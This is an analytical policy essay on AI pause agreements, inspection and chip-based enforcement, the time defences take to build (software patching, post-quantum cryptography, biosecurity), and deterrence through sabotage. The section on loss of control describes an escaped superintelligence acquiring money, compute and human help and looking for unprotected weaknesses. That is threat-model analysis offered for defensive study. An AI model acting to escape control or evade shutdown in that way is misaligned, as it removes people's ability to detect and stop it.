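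A treaty with a fixed standard of inspection would therefore become less safe over time. Suppose inspectors can find any breakout within ten months. At the start of the pause, this leaves the leader two months to spare. A year later, the follower can catch up in 8.6 months, possibly before the inspectors find the breakout.

The planned length of the pause also matters, because a breakout has to succeed before the leader's scheduled restart. In the example, the pause lasts 36 months, and after about month 31.8 too little time remains for the follower to catch up. The dangerous period therefore runs from month 18.9, when monitoring becomes too expensive, to month 31.8. On the same figures, a pause of up to about 26 months would have no such period, because fewer than 6.89 months would remain after month 18.9.

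This favours short pauses with a fixed end, even though Finke fears late preparations for racing. It is a problem for Plan A, an AI Futures Project proposal for the United States and China to pause from 2035 to 2040. If the figures in Gan's example applied, the dangerous period would last more than three of those five years.

### What moves the closing date

The growth of computing power and the cost of monitoring affect the closing date most.

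| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8, when a breakout could no longer succeed before the scheduled restart |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
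| Full-speed development would take 36 months instead of 18 | 19.1 |

Halving the cost of monitoring shortens the critical window to 3.45 months. Doubling it lengthens the window to 13.79 months, which is more than the 12 months available on the first day.

Governments have some influence over both main inputs. If computing power stopped growing, the response window would stop shrinking. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) consider a halt to chip production feasible because so few companies are involved. Only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that advanced AI chips need, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. But a halt would also limit ordinary AI services, so each country would gain less from the agreement and spend less on monitoring.

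The closing date also depends on what makes a breakout decisive. Gan assumes that the leader loses its position as soon as the follower overtakes its paused AI. But if the follower breaks out on the first day and the leader waits the full 36 months, the leader still reaches the final stage of development first, at month 39.6, because the follower has nobody to copy once it is ahead and advances slowly. This follower's breakout is decisive only if the follower can use its temporary lead, for example to disable the leader's computer networks.

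Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost for illustration, and had no evidence for how much governments value control. The game also has only one follower. With a third capable country, monitoring would have to deter one more country from cheating, and a country outside the agreement could catch up without breaking any promise. The model also leaves out repeated renewals, which might help an agreement last, since a country that expects to renew has more to lose by cheating.

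### What inspectors would have to find

Nobody knows what the monitoring intensity in Gan's example would cost, but the cost would probably rise during a pause. Koopmanschap and Barten divide monitoring into controlling known chips, tracking new ones and finding hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first, as better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for dangerous AI.

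Satellites can reliably detect data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but smaller sites look more like ordinary buildings. Using public sources, Epoch AI located facilities containing 15% of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips, although it searched only for large ones. It traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them. Inspectors with legal powers would do better, but they would begin with millions of chips to account for.

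Gan's model assumes that the unit cost of monitoring stays constant. If that cost rose by 25% in the first year, the agreement would end at about month 12 instead of month 18.9. Schelling warned that inspection plans go out of date quickly. Between two conferences on a nuclear test ban, somebody found facts or ideas that made the ban look harder to police, and he thought negotiators should expect such discoveries every time.

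Secret research on algorithms is even harder to find. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that about half of the algorithmic innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, required fewer than eight H100 chips. No known method could find every cluster of that size. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret project would eventually need more chips and become easier to detect.

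People may be easier to monitor than chips. Scher puts the number of researchers who matter in the tens of thousands and suggests rewarding those who report secret projects. The US Securities and Exchange Commission already gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher informally guesses that a criminal ban would cut frontier AI research to 1–10% of its earlier level. Whistleblowing would provide less warning as AI systems took over the research, since a secret project would then need fewer people who might report it.

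Gan counts the resources that monitoring uses but leaves out what inspectors might reveal to a rival, which Coe and Vaynman consider so important. Suppose each country also loses 0.3 in security by accepting inspections, whether or not it later cheats. Each would then spend at most 1.2 on monitoring, the critical window would rise to 8.6 months, and the agreement would end at about month 12.

### Rivals that are nearly equal

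An agreement ends sooner if the follower relies less on diffusion, because it then needs less time to catch up. Equal rivals have no gap to close, so Gan defines the response window between them as the time one would need to build a decisive lead by cheating. The lead is measured in months of progress at full speed from the start of the pause.

| Rivals | Response window at the start (months) | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
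|---|---|---|
| Follower six months behind, 81% of its progress from diffusion | 12.0 | 18.9 |
| Same gap, 61% from diffusion | 9.1 | 8.0 |
| Same gap, 41% from diffusion | 7.6 | 2.5 |
| Same gap, equal computing power and no diffusion | 4.4 | Never holds |
| Equal rivals, six-month lead is decisive | 6.0 | Never holds |
| Equal rivals, nine-month lead is decisive | 9.0 | 5.7 |
| Equal rivals, 12-month lead is decisive | 12.0 | 12.4 |
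| Equal rivals, 18-month lead is decisive | 18.0 | 22.8 |

Between equals, if a lead of Δ months is decisive and the pause has lasted d months, the response window is

12 × log₂[1 + (2^(Δ/12) − 1) × 2^(−d/12)].

The 12s in the formula are the number of months research capacity takes to double. If a 12-month lead is decisive, the window after a year is 12 × log₂(1.5), or about seven months.

Aschenbrenner's objection is strongest here. If equal rivals could gain a decisive advantage from a lead of six months or less, no agreement would hold at the example's monitoring cost. Halving that cost could let an agreement hold until about month 11 in the six-month case. If any lead were decisive, no amount of monitoring would work, because a breakout would put the cheating side ahead immediately.

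Even close rivals can have unequal stakes. If the leader would get 55% of the control in a race, the follower has less to gain from an agreement that preserves the leader's advantage. The follower then has more reason to attempt a breakout, and the agreement ends at month 10.8. With a 60% share for the leader, the agreement ends at month 2.9.

The leader can also cheat. The main example treats its temptation to do so as fixed, giving the follower 12 months to respond to a breakout however many chips the leader has added. If that window also shrinks as computing power grows, and 12 months of full-speed progress would be decisive, the agreement ends at month 12.4 rather than 18.9.

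If diffusion supplied 80% of China's progress, China would take about eight months to catch up, only a month longer than the critical window. Without diffusion, an agreement could not start at the example's monitoring cost, even if China had only a quarter of America's computing power. In that case the gap would have to be at least 4.9 months, and it was about four months in August 2026.

### When an agreement has an opening date

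The leader's threat to race may not hold an agreement together if a race is very dangerous. The chance of catastrophe if both countries race is set at 40% in the game, but it is 80% at the start of the pause in Gan's wider scenario. With the other values unchanged, a race is then worth 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 = −0.2 to the leader, while waiting is worth at least 0. The leader would rather let the follower advance than join a race that would probably kill everyone. A follower that understands this has no reason to fear detection, so no amount of monitoring will deter it from cheating.

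Safety research during the pause makes a later race less dangerous, so after 6.1 months restarting becomes better than waiting, and the threat to restart becomes credible. By month 10.4, the response window is too short for monitoring that both countries would pay for. The agreement can therefore hold by itself for only a little over four months, and the countries would need some other reason to comply for the first six.

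In a case with a smaller danger, full-speed development by one country has a 25% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a race between two has a 28% chance. The threat to restart is credible from the first day, but the countries gain too little from cooperating to justify much monitoring. The agreement holds only until month 0.1, or month 5.3 if monitoring costs half as much.

This appears to contradict the argument that greater danger makes restraint more stable. The two arguments differ in how much risk a country runs by advancing alone. In *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, that risk is as high as in a race between two countries, so enough danger removes the temptation to cheat. In Gan's game, a lone country can face a lower risk, so cheating may remain attractive even when a race would be disastrous. Gan's game also leaves out threats of sanctions or sabotage, which a government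 could use instead of restarting its own programme.

### Inspections or rules built into chips

Aarne and Petrie compare two kinds of agreement that rely on a secure processor attached to each AI chip. In an inspection-based agreement, the processor reports what the chip has computed, and governments decide how to respond to a violation. In a rule-based agreement, the chip blocks forbidden work, such as training a large model that has not passed certain safety tests. Changing the rules requires digital signatures from all or most parties.

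If an agreement lets both sides keep their chips but restricts how they use them, and inspectors find a violation, the other side can immediately use its own chips without restriction, so the violator gains little. But the whole agreement may collapse at once, leaving both sides with large stocks of chips ready for a race.

Rules built into the chips prevent such a sudden collapse. A state that makes its own chips can leave the agreement by producing unrestricted ones, but this takes time, so others can react. The danger is that one state secretly finds a way to unlock its existing chips. Its rivals' chips would still be restricted, and that state could refuse to sign the update that would unlock them.

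Suppose winning is worth 1.5 and a race carries a 10% risk of catastrophe. Suppose also that a side that cheats has a 55% chance of winning under inspections and an 80% chance after unlocking its chips. By Aarne and Petrie's formula, cheating is worth 0.74 under inspections and 1.08 with unlocked chips, compared with 1 for complying. But an attempt to unlock the chips might fail. If failure led to an even race, worth 0.675, the attempt would be better than complying only if its chance of success were above about 80%.

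Aarne and Petrie conclude that inspections would probably be more stable, provided they actually address the dangers. They make an exception for a violation so powerful that a few hours of it would be decisive, since nobody could respond in time. In 2025 they did not find such a violation very plausible.

Built-in rules may have another advantage. In Gan's model, the response window under inspections shrinks as both sides accumulate chips, because a cheat could use its chips for a breakout. If the chips could not run forbidden research, adding more would not help a cheat unless it could unlock them. A rule-based agreement might therefore last longer than an inspection-based one, but a side that broke the locks might gain a larger advantage over the other.

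Both sides would have to trust the locks. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each bloc could supply its own security processor, and the chip would shut down if the two processors disagreed. An international body could also test a random sample of finished devices. Testing one in a thousand would give it a 63% chance of sampling at least one device from a compromised batch of 1,000.

An agreement could combine the two approaches by giving chips licences that expire. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a scheme in which a chip falls to 1% of its normal performance when its licence runs out. This would help if a government said it had lost some chips and its rival suspected it of hiding them in a secret data centre. The parties could refuse to renew the missing chips' licences, and the government could show good faith by agreeing. But enforcement built into hardware is still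 largely theoretical and would take years to spread.

If governments trust neither the inspections nor the locks, they can switch the chips off and let rival inspectors confirm that they are off. *The Closing Window* (2026) treats this as a last resort because it also ends the economic benefits of running existing AI. In Gan's game, if the shutdown lowered each country's payoff by 0.5 for as long as it lasted, whether that country complied or secretly advanced, the critical window would rise from 6.89 months to 14.3. But the agreement could start only if the shutdown also made monitoring at least 16% cheaper.

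## Building protective defences in time

A government can make its own country harder to attack even if its rivals refuse to sign an agreement or an existing one is about to end. But some defences take as long to build as a treaty takes to negotiate. They will be ready in time only if the capability they guard against spreads slowly enough.

### How long a capability stays rare

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains why defenders usually get some time to prepare before a dangerous capability spreads. Such a capability, for example exploiting flaws in other people's software, probably requires a very strong model, so it appears first at the few developers that spend most on computing power. As training gets cheaper, more developers can afford the same capability, while the biggest spenders move on to stronger models. Training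 an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test, for instance, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

Two trends drive the fall. AI chips doubled their performance per dollar about every two years, and image-recognition algorithms needed half as much computing power every nine months. Together, these rates make a fixed capability about 3.6 times cheaper each year. If it costs C when it first appears, a developer with a budget of B can afford it after

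ln(C/B)/ln 3.6 years.

If C is $100 million, that is 1.8 years for a company with $10 million, 3.6 years for a criminal group with $1 million and 5.4 years for a group with $100,000.

These figures assume that everyone must train their own model. If a developer publishes a model's parameters, anyone with suitable hardware can run it straight away, and nobody can take it back. In 2026, open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by only four to seven months in cyber capabilities, so defenders against cyberattacks may have months rather than the years the formula gives.

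Toner (2025), in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, called this interval the adaptation buffer. She was answering a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous models away from malicious actors indefinitely by tracking chips, guarding model weights and adding safeguards to the models. Toner objected that such controls have to cover a fixed level of capability, which gets cheaper to reach every year. She compared this to a world where a bomb needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to watch everyone who owned a large plot of land.

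The Knight First Amendment Institute points out that nuclear controls required decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, even though enriched uranium can be traced. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, argue that restrictions on developing and spreading AI become less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that they block useful applications along with harmful ones. They want governments to put more effort into reducing the harm a capability does once it has spread.

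Toner would still delay the spread for a while. Developers already keep their newest models private for months before open equivalents appear, and she considers that delay valuable. Governments can also gain time by anticipating a capability. Some AI companies run trials that measure how much their models would help people make biological weapons, and a worrying result lets governments start work on defences before the danger is widespread.

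Let d be the time a defence takes to deploy, b the length of the buffer, and w the warning a government gets before the capability first appears. If it starts work as soon as the warning comes, it finishes in time if

d ≤ w + b.

A government with a seven-month buffer and five months of warning can complete any defence that takes up to a year to build. A two-year programme would leave the country exposed for twelve months. Delaying open models by three months, or getting the forecast three months sooner, would cut that to nine.

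### Repairing software

Software repair should be among the quickest defences, because a developer can write a patch in hours and send it out over the internet. In April 2026 Anthropic began a large test of that speed, Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 partners early access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could find flaws in important software before attackers had models as strong. By late May, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic concluded that people could no longer verify, report and patch flaws as fast as AI found them.

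Anthropic (2026) also scans open-source software itself and publishes a running count, which stood as follows on 2 November.

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates that Claude models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

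Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went directly to maintainers without outside review, so some of them may be false alarms.

In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the security company VulnCheck counts only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. That is 15 more than in September, although Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 candidate flaws since then. More than 1,600 entries were duplicates.

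The ledger probably understates the repairs. In September, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) had already reported 202 fixes in the ledger and 421 in Anthropic's headline count. By November the headline count had risen by 208, so maintainers were still fixing flaws even though the ledger hardly moved. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) argues that part of VulnCheck's criticism misreads Anthropic's figures, and notes that the ledger leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and patch in their own products. Techzine reported that Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox.

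Anthropic's own figures still show a serious backlog. Maintainers had 4,458 reported flaws left to patch in November, and had been patching about 104 a month. At that rate they would need 43 months to clear the backlog, even if no new reports arrived. To finish within a seven-month buffer, they would have to patch six times as fast. This estimate is somewhat pessimistic because many of the reports were only weeks old and some will need no patch.

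Maintainers also spend time on reports that turn out to be wrong or trivial. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program cURL, had assessed 34 of 45 reports from Anthropic by early November. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) says that 19 of the 34 were not vulnerabilities and six were real but minor. Garrity found that, among flaws both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude put 91.5% in the top two severity categories and the maintainers put 51.3% there.

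Anthropic has responded by moving some of the checking to maintainers. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes a service that scans projects for free and leaves maintainers to sort the results. VulnCheck objects that this adds to the burden on the people Glasswing was meant to help. But a maintainer who knows the code may judge a report faster than an outside firm, and nobody has yet shown which arrangement gets more flaws fixed.

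AI could also write the patches. In 2026, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six serious flaws (*Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*). The models often closed only some of the routes an attacker could use, or changed how the program behaved, and the researchers concluded that skilled engineers still had to supervise them. Newer models may well do better, and better patch writing would shorten the whole process more than finding flaws faster would.

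A patch protects only those who install it, and it can show attackers where the flaw was. *Infosecurity* magazine, citing the ratings company Moody's, reported in October that exploited flaws typically take three months to patch. If a flaw waits four months to be reviewed and fixed, and the patch then takes three months to install, the defence uses up a seven-month buffer.

So far, attackers have made little use of what Glasswing found. VulnCheck traced 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic and knew of attacks using only two of them. The count alone doesn't show whether defenders fixed the important flaws in time or most of the flaws were never much use to attackers.

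### Replacing cryptographic standards

Cryptography protects bank transfers, software updates and military messages, and replacing it takes far longer than patching a program. In 2016, the US standards institute, NIST, began searching for methods that could withstand quantum computers. It published the first of these post-quantum standards in August 2024. Federal agencies originally had until 2035 to adopt them, but *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reported that a 2026 executive order moved the deadline to 2030. Even on the faster schedule, the whole effort will have taken about 14 years.

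AI then gave governments another reason to hurry. On 2 December 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of national security systems to move faster. Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first. They named no algorithms, kept their methods secret, and said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the post-quantum standards. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use.

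Both laboratories brought forward their own move to the new standards, which had been several years away, to the first half of 2027. Others have later dates.

| Organisation | Target |
|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | First half of 2027 |
| Google | 2029 |
| US federal agencies | 2030 |
| UK organisations, highest-priority systems | 1 January 2031 |

KBY Technologies' *NCSC Post-Quantum Cryptography Advice* (2026) shows that the British date did not change after the American warning. Eight technology companies, including Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, backed a faster transition in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026) but set no common deadline.

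If two laboratories found such weaknesses independently within months, a third might too. If the discoveries date from October 2026 and a rival is seven months behind, it would find the weaknesses in May 2027. By then the two laboratories might have just finished building their defences, but the US government could have more than three years of work left. Nobody has said publicly how hard the weaknesses are to exploit, so the rival would not necessarily be able to read everyone's messages.

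The deadline for protecting secrets comes before the date when someone breaks the encryption. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*, reported the agency's warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted communications, which they could store until they can read them. The mathematician Michele Mosca proposed a rule for quantum computers that applies here. If messages must stay secret for x years and the migration takes y years, they are safe only if x + y is less than the number of years until someone breaks the old cryptography. If secrets matter for ten years and the migration takes four, the old methods would have to last more than 14 years. A faster migration protects future messages, but not those that adversaries have already recorded.

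The new standards may also need replacing one day. A few days before the joint statement, Anthropic published separate research that weakened the mathematical case for two of them. Anthropic found no practical way to break either, but said it was "somewhat less confident" in them over the long run, as Otto reported. Defenders therefore have reason to build systems whose cryptography they can change without replacing the equipment. Such systems cost more at first but shorten every later migration. The NSA warned that some equipment on sale today may be impossible to secure later.

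### Screening, stockpiles and infrastructure

Most of the defences Toner suggests against biological attack and large-scale sabotage involve laboratories, factories or regulators, so they take longer to build than software. Published timelines for a few programmes give some idea of how long.

In DNA synthesis screening, companies that make DNA to order check both the sequence and the customer. President Biden's executive order on AI called for a screening framework in October 2023, and from April 2025 federally funded researchers were supposed to buy only from companies that followed it. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework, so the delay was longer than the planned 18 months.

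Medical stockpiles depend on manufacturing. The US government ordered 20 million doses of a safer smallpox vaccine in 2007, and the manufacturer finished delivering them in 2013. The supply of large equipment is an important limit on protecting infrastructure. In 2024 the US National Infrastructure Advisory Council put the average wait for a power transformer at about 120 weeks, and the wait for the largest ones at up to 210 weeks.

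The following table compares these times with a seven-month buffer, which is the upper end of the measured cyber gap, and a two-year buffer. It assumes that nobody starts work before the capability first appears.

| Defence | Time to deploy | Exposed with a 7-month buffer | Exposed with a 24-month buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching exploited software flaws | 3 months | None | None |
| DNA synthesis screening, as planned | 18 months | 11 months | None |
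| Spare power transformers, average wait | 28 months | 21 months | 4 months |
| Smallpox vaccine stockpile | About 72 months | 65 months | 48 months |
| Federal move to post-quantum standards, from publication | At least 65 months | At least 58 months | At least 41 months |

The buffer for biological weapons could be longer than for cyberattacks, because an attacker also needs laboratory skills and materials. But governments could comfortably build only the first of these defences within seven months. For the others, they would need warning or would have to start before they know exactly what they will face.

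AI may speed up some of this work, though less than it speeds up the danger. Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine within days of the virus's genome being published, but no Western country authorised a fully tested vaccine until 326 days after publication, mostly because of trials and manufacturing. Regulators also added delays. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives the example of a key American meeting on the Pfizer vaccine, held almost a month after the trial results came out. One possible reason is that officials must announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead.

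The same paper argues that speeding up technology has the same effect as slowing down everything that doesn't speed up with it. If a century of technological progress took ten years, it would be roughly as if decision-makers were awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day. During a five-year stockpiling programme, technology would then change as much as it normally does in fifty years.

This favours starting the slowest defences first. A government that expects transformative AI in four years can wait to train staff to install patches faster, but it can't recover a year lost on grid transformers or vaccines. It also has little reason to regret such spending if the forecast is wrong, because spare transformers help after storms and screening would help against bioterrorists who had no AI.

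### Favouring defensive technology

Governments can also try to influence which technologies arrive first. In *Differential technology development* (2022), Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues propose that governments delay technologies that increase risk and advance those that reduce it. Technologies that reduce risk include safety technologies, which make a dangerous technology less likely to cause harm; defensive technologies, which limit the harm it does; and substitutes, which offer similar benefits with less danger.

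This approach depends on defences arriving before the threats they counter. If an AI that can design pathogens is 36 months away and a broad antiviral drug is 48 months away, the world faces a year without protection. A government could close the gap by speeding up the drug by 12 months, delaying the AI by 12 months, or doing six months of each. A programme that sped up both by six months would leave the gap unchanged, which is a risk where defensive research also advances AI in general.

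Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, made a similar case in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He called his approach defensive acceleration and applied it to areas including cybersecurity, protection against disease and resilient infrastructure. He prefers defences that do not depend on a central authority, because an authority strong enough to control every dangerous technology would itself be dangerous.

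It can be hard to tell which technologies are defensive. Glasswing gave Mythos Preview to defenders, but its ability to find flaws would be just as useful to an attacker. The programme was defensive because of who had access and when. Pilz and colleagues think developers with the strongest models may be able to protect others from weaker models in this way. They also warn that some fields, such as biotechnology, may favour the attacker so much that a better model is not enough to defend against a worse one.

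### RAND's Rideout strategy

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes a national strategy centred on resilience. Frelinger and Mueller think an all-out race to AGI would be dangerous, and that states would race because they believe the first to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They want the United States to make its AI ecosystem more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled forces. The strategy's priority is to avoid disaster whatever course AI development takes, not to win the race or slow it down.

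Frelinger and Mueller draw on developments that stabilised the Cold War. A nuclear power that could survive an attack and retaliate had less reason to fire at the first alarm, and its rival had less to gain from attacking. Similarly, a state that could withstand a rival's first months with AGI would have less reason to panic about coming second.

The earlier RAND game shows what such a strategy could achieve. First place is worth 10 and second place 2, a country that accelerates alone has a 70% chance of coming first, and acceleration by either or both lowers both countries' payoffs by 1. Suppose resilience raises the value of second place to 6 for the United States but leaves it at 2 for China. China still does better by accelerating. It gets 6.6 instead of 6 if the United States holds back, and 5 instead of 3.4 if the United States accelerates. The United States then does better by accelerating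 too, getting 7 instead of 6.2. Resilience in the United States alone therefore doesn't stop the race, but it raises the American payoff from 5 to 7. If second place became worth 6 to China as well, both countries could hold back, as in the earlier example of shared research.

Resilience is a good choice when nobody knows how much time is left, because it helps whether or not talks succeed. But it can become part of the competition. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that even modest advantages in resilience could become decisive over time. A rival may also fear a defence that would protect its opponent from retaliation. The United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences by treaty in 1972 partly for that reason. Better software security is unlikely to cause such fears, but a system for countering a rival's AI-enabled forces might.

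Two other proposals from RAND researchers combine resilience with arrangements between states. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* pairs resilience with mutual restraint as an alternative to threats of preventive war. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) argues that people will keep meaningful control over their lives alongside AI only if the major powers are stable enough for people to build the institutions this requires.

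### Where the danger is loss of control

All of these defences work best against people who misuse AI, or against AI systems no stronger than the defenders' own. Toner says her argument does not extend to AI takeover. Societies have long experience of adapting to the misuse of new tools, but none of dealing with machines more capable than people.

Much of the difference comes from the buffer b, the time between a capability's first appearance and its spread. Against misuse, defenders can use the strongest models during that time. If the strongest model is itself out of control, the danger begins when the capability first appears, so b is zero. Any defence then has to be ready within the warning time w, and the defenders have only weaker systems to work with. An AI far more capable than the defenders could look for a weakness that nobody had thought to protect.

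A country's own defences also can't stop another country from building such a system. If the United States spends five years securing its networks while a careless developer elsewhere creates a superintelligence that escapes, the harm could cross borders. The case for an agreement is that only a limit covering every capable developer addresses the danger at its source. Pilz and colleagues also support early restrictions on capabilities that are uncontrollable or heavily favour attackers, though they generally expect capabilities to spread.

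Defenders of resilience can reply that an escaped AI might at first need money, computing power and human help, and would have to get them through the same insecure networks and careless suppliers that criminals use. Strong defences would slow it down and give people more chances to notice it and switch it off. Bernardi and colleagues include loss of control to AI decision-makers among the problems that societal adaptation could reduce.

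How much time this would add depends on how fast AI improves. Suppose new defences make an attack ten times as difficult. If AI becomes three times as good at attacking each year, it will cancel out the added difficulty in about two years and one month. If it becomes thirty times as good each year, that will take about eight months. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that AI capabilities have been growing as if the computing power used in training increased more than 30-fold each year, though a model trained with 30 times the computing power isn't necessarily 30 times better at attacking.

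Buterin accepted in *d/acc: one year later* (2025) that speeding up defences might not be enough if superintelligence was only a few years away. As a last resort, he suggested that governments prepare a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. That would give defenders time to catch up, but the countries that make and own most of the chips would have to cooperate.

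Resilience can also help an agreement last. If a country had secure networks and weapons that a rival's AI could not easily disable, a rival that cheated would need a bigger lead to win. In Gan's model, an agreement between equal rivals lasts longer when winning requires a bigger lead.

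## Deterrence, sabotage and the fear of being overtaken

Resilience makes being overtaken less dangerous, but much of it takes years to build. A government that expects a rival to gain a decisive advantage before that resilience is in place may consider using force to stop it. Both sides would probably lose from a confrontation, so in principle they could find a deal that each prefers. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) and Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) explain why they may fail. A state that is about to become much stronger can't credibly promise not to use its new strength, so its rival may attack before the balance shifts.

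### Why a promise may not be enough

Suppose a leader and a follower equally share benefits worth 10 a year, and each looks 20 years ahead. If the follower forces a confrontation now, it expects to keep half of the total 200, minus 20 for the damage, or 80. If it waits, the leader acquires decisive AI at the end of the year and allows the follower only 10% of the remaining 190, or 19. Even if the leader gave the follower all of this year's benefits, waiting would be worth only 29.

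The leader would also get 80 from a confrontation and would like to avoid one. If it promised the follower 40% of the benefits after the shift, the follower would expect 81 and the leader 119. But the leader would have to keep this promise when the follower could no longer punish it for breaking its word.

The same shift is less dangerous if it happens slowly. Suppose the share the follower could win in a confrontation falls a little each year. If the leader hands over all of that year's benefits, the follower loses nothing by waiting as long as its share falls by no more than about 2.6 percentage points, because it can still confront the leader next year. At that rate, a fall from 50% to 10% would take about 15 years. Powell argues more generally that bargaining breaks down when power shifts faster than the rising state can compensate its rival.

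A longer lead time doesn't solve the problem if both sides know when a sudden shift will come. If the shift is due in four years, the follower can safely wait for three, but must then choose between a payoff of 65 from a confrontation and a payoff of at most 26 from waiting longer.

If nobody knows when the shift will come, a short lead time makes the follower act sooner. Let h be the chance that the shift comes in any given year. A follower that waits a year gets at most 10, and then has a position worth 75 if the shift has not come or 19 if it has. Waiting is worth at most 85 − 56h, compared with 80 for a confrontation now. The follower should wait only if h is below about 9%, which means the shift is expected to take more than 11 years. Some current forecasts are shorter than that and others are longer.

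The damage a confrontation would do to the follower matters just as much. If that damage were above 71 instead of 20, the follower would wait even if a sudden shift were only a year away. A war between nuclear powers could easily do that much damage. A cyberattack that ruined a training run might do the attacker very little harm, which makes covert sabotage more tempting than open war.

### How large the shift would be

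Some proposals try to make the leader's promise binding. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, finds it hard to imagine anything the United States could do before gaining dominance that would restrain it afterwards, because international pressure would no longer work. One possibility he mentions is instructing the AI never to help overthrow a foreign government and to block any attempt to build a successor without that rule. China would need some way to check those instructions, and Delaney doubts that Washington would want to restrict itself so tightly.

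The follower may not need a promise if it can protect itself. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) contains differing views on how dangerous the transition would be. In one chapter, Fearon argues that AGI would not make it safe to attack a well-prepared nuclear power, because nobody could realistically test a disarming strike and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and keep its command systems off networks. In the example, a follower whose nuclear weapons secured it 40% of later benefits would have no reason to attack.

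But governments act on what they believe. Karl Mueller points out in the same volume that the fear of a disarming strike could provoke a preventive attack even if such a strike were impossible.

Rendall and colleagues note that states have fought preventive wars when they feared that a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage. They add that this may not happen with AI, because leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and it is hard to picture one nuclear power attacking another over apparently harmless research. They think this could change if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. Taiwan adds to the danger because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and is already a possible cause of war between the United States and China.

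### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose turning the temptation to attack into a system of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). They argue that a state that sees a rival trying to reach superintelligence alone will sabotage the project, because the state is in danger whether the rival keeps control of the AI or loses it. A rival that expects sabotage should therefore not make the attempt.

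Possible attacks range from cyberattacks on training runs to missile strikes on data centres. Delaney's list also includes cutting cables, assassinating researchers and exploding nuclear weapons high in the atmosphere to destroy electronics across the United States. A state would start with the mildest measures to show that it was serious and leave time for talks.

MAIM's supporters think AI projects are already vulnerable enough for the threat of sabotage to work. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, point to lax security at most AI laboratories, fragile chip supply chains, and data centres too large and hot to bury easily. To make deterrence more stable, they want states to discuss which activities would provoke sabotage, allow some inspection and avoid fortifying their projects heavily. The original proposal also recommends building data centres away from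 cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

MAIM's name recalls mutual assured destruction, under which each nuclear power can retaliate after an attack, but MAIM relies on disabling a project before it succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore argue, in reply to several critics, that MAIM doesn't require a force that can survive a first strike, or even knowledge of who carried out the sabotage.

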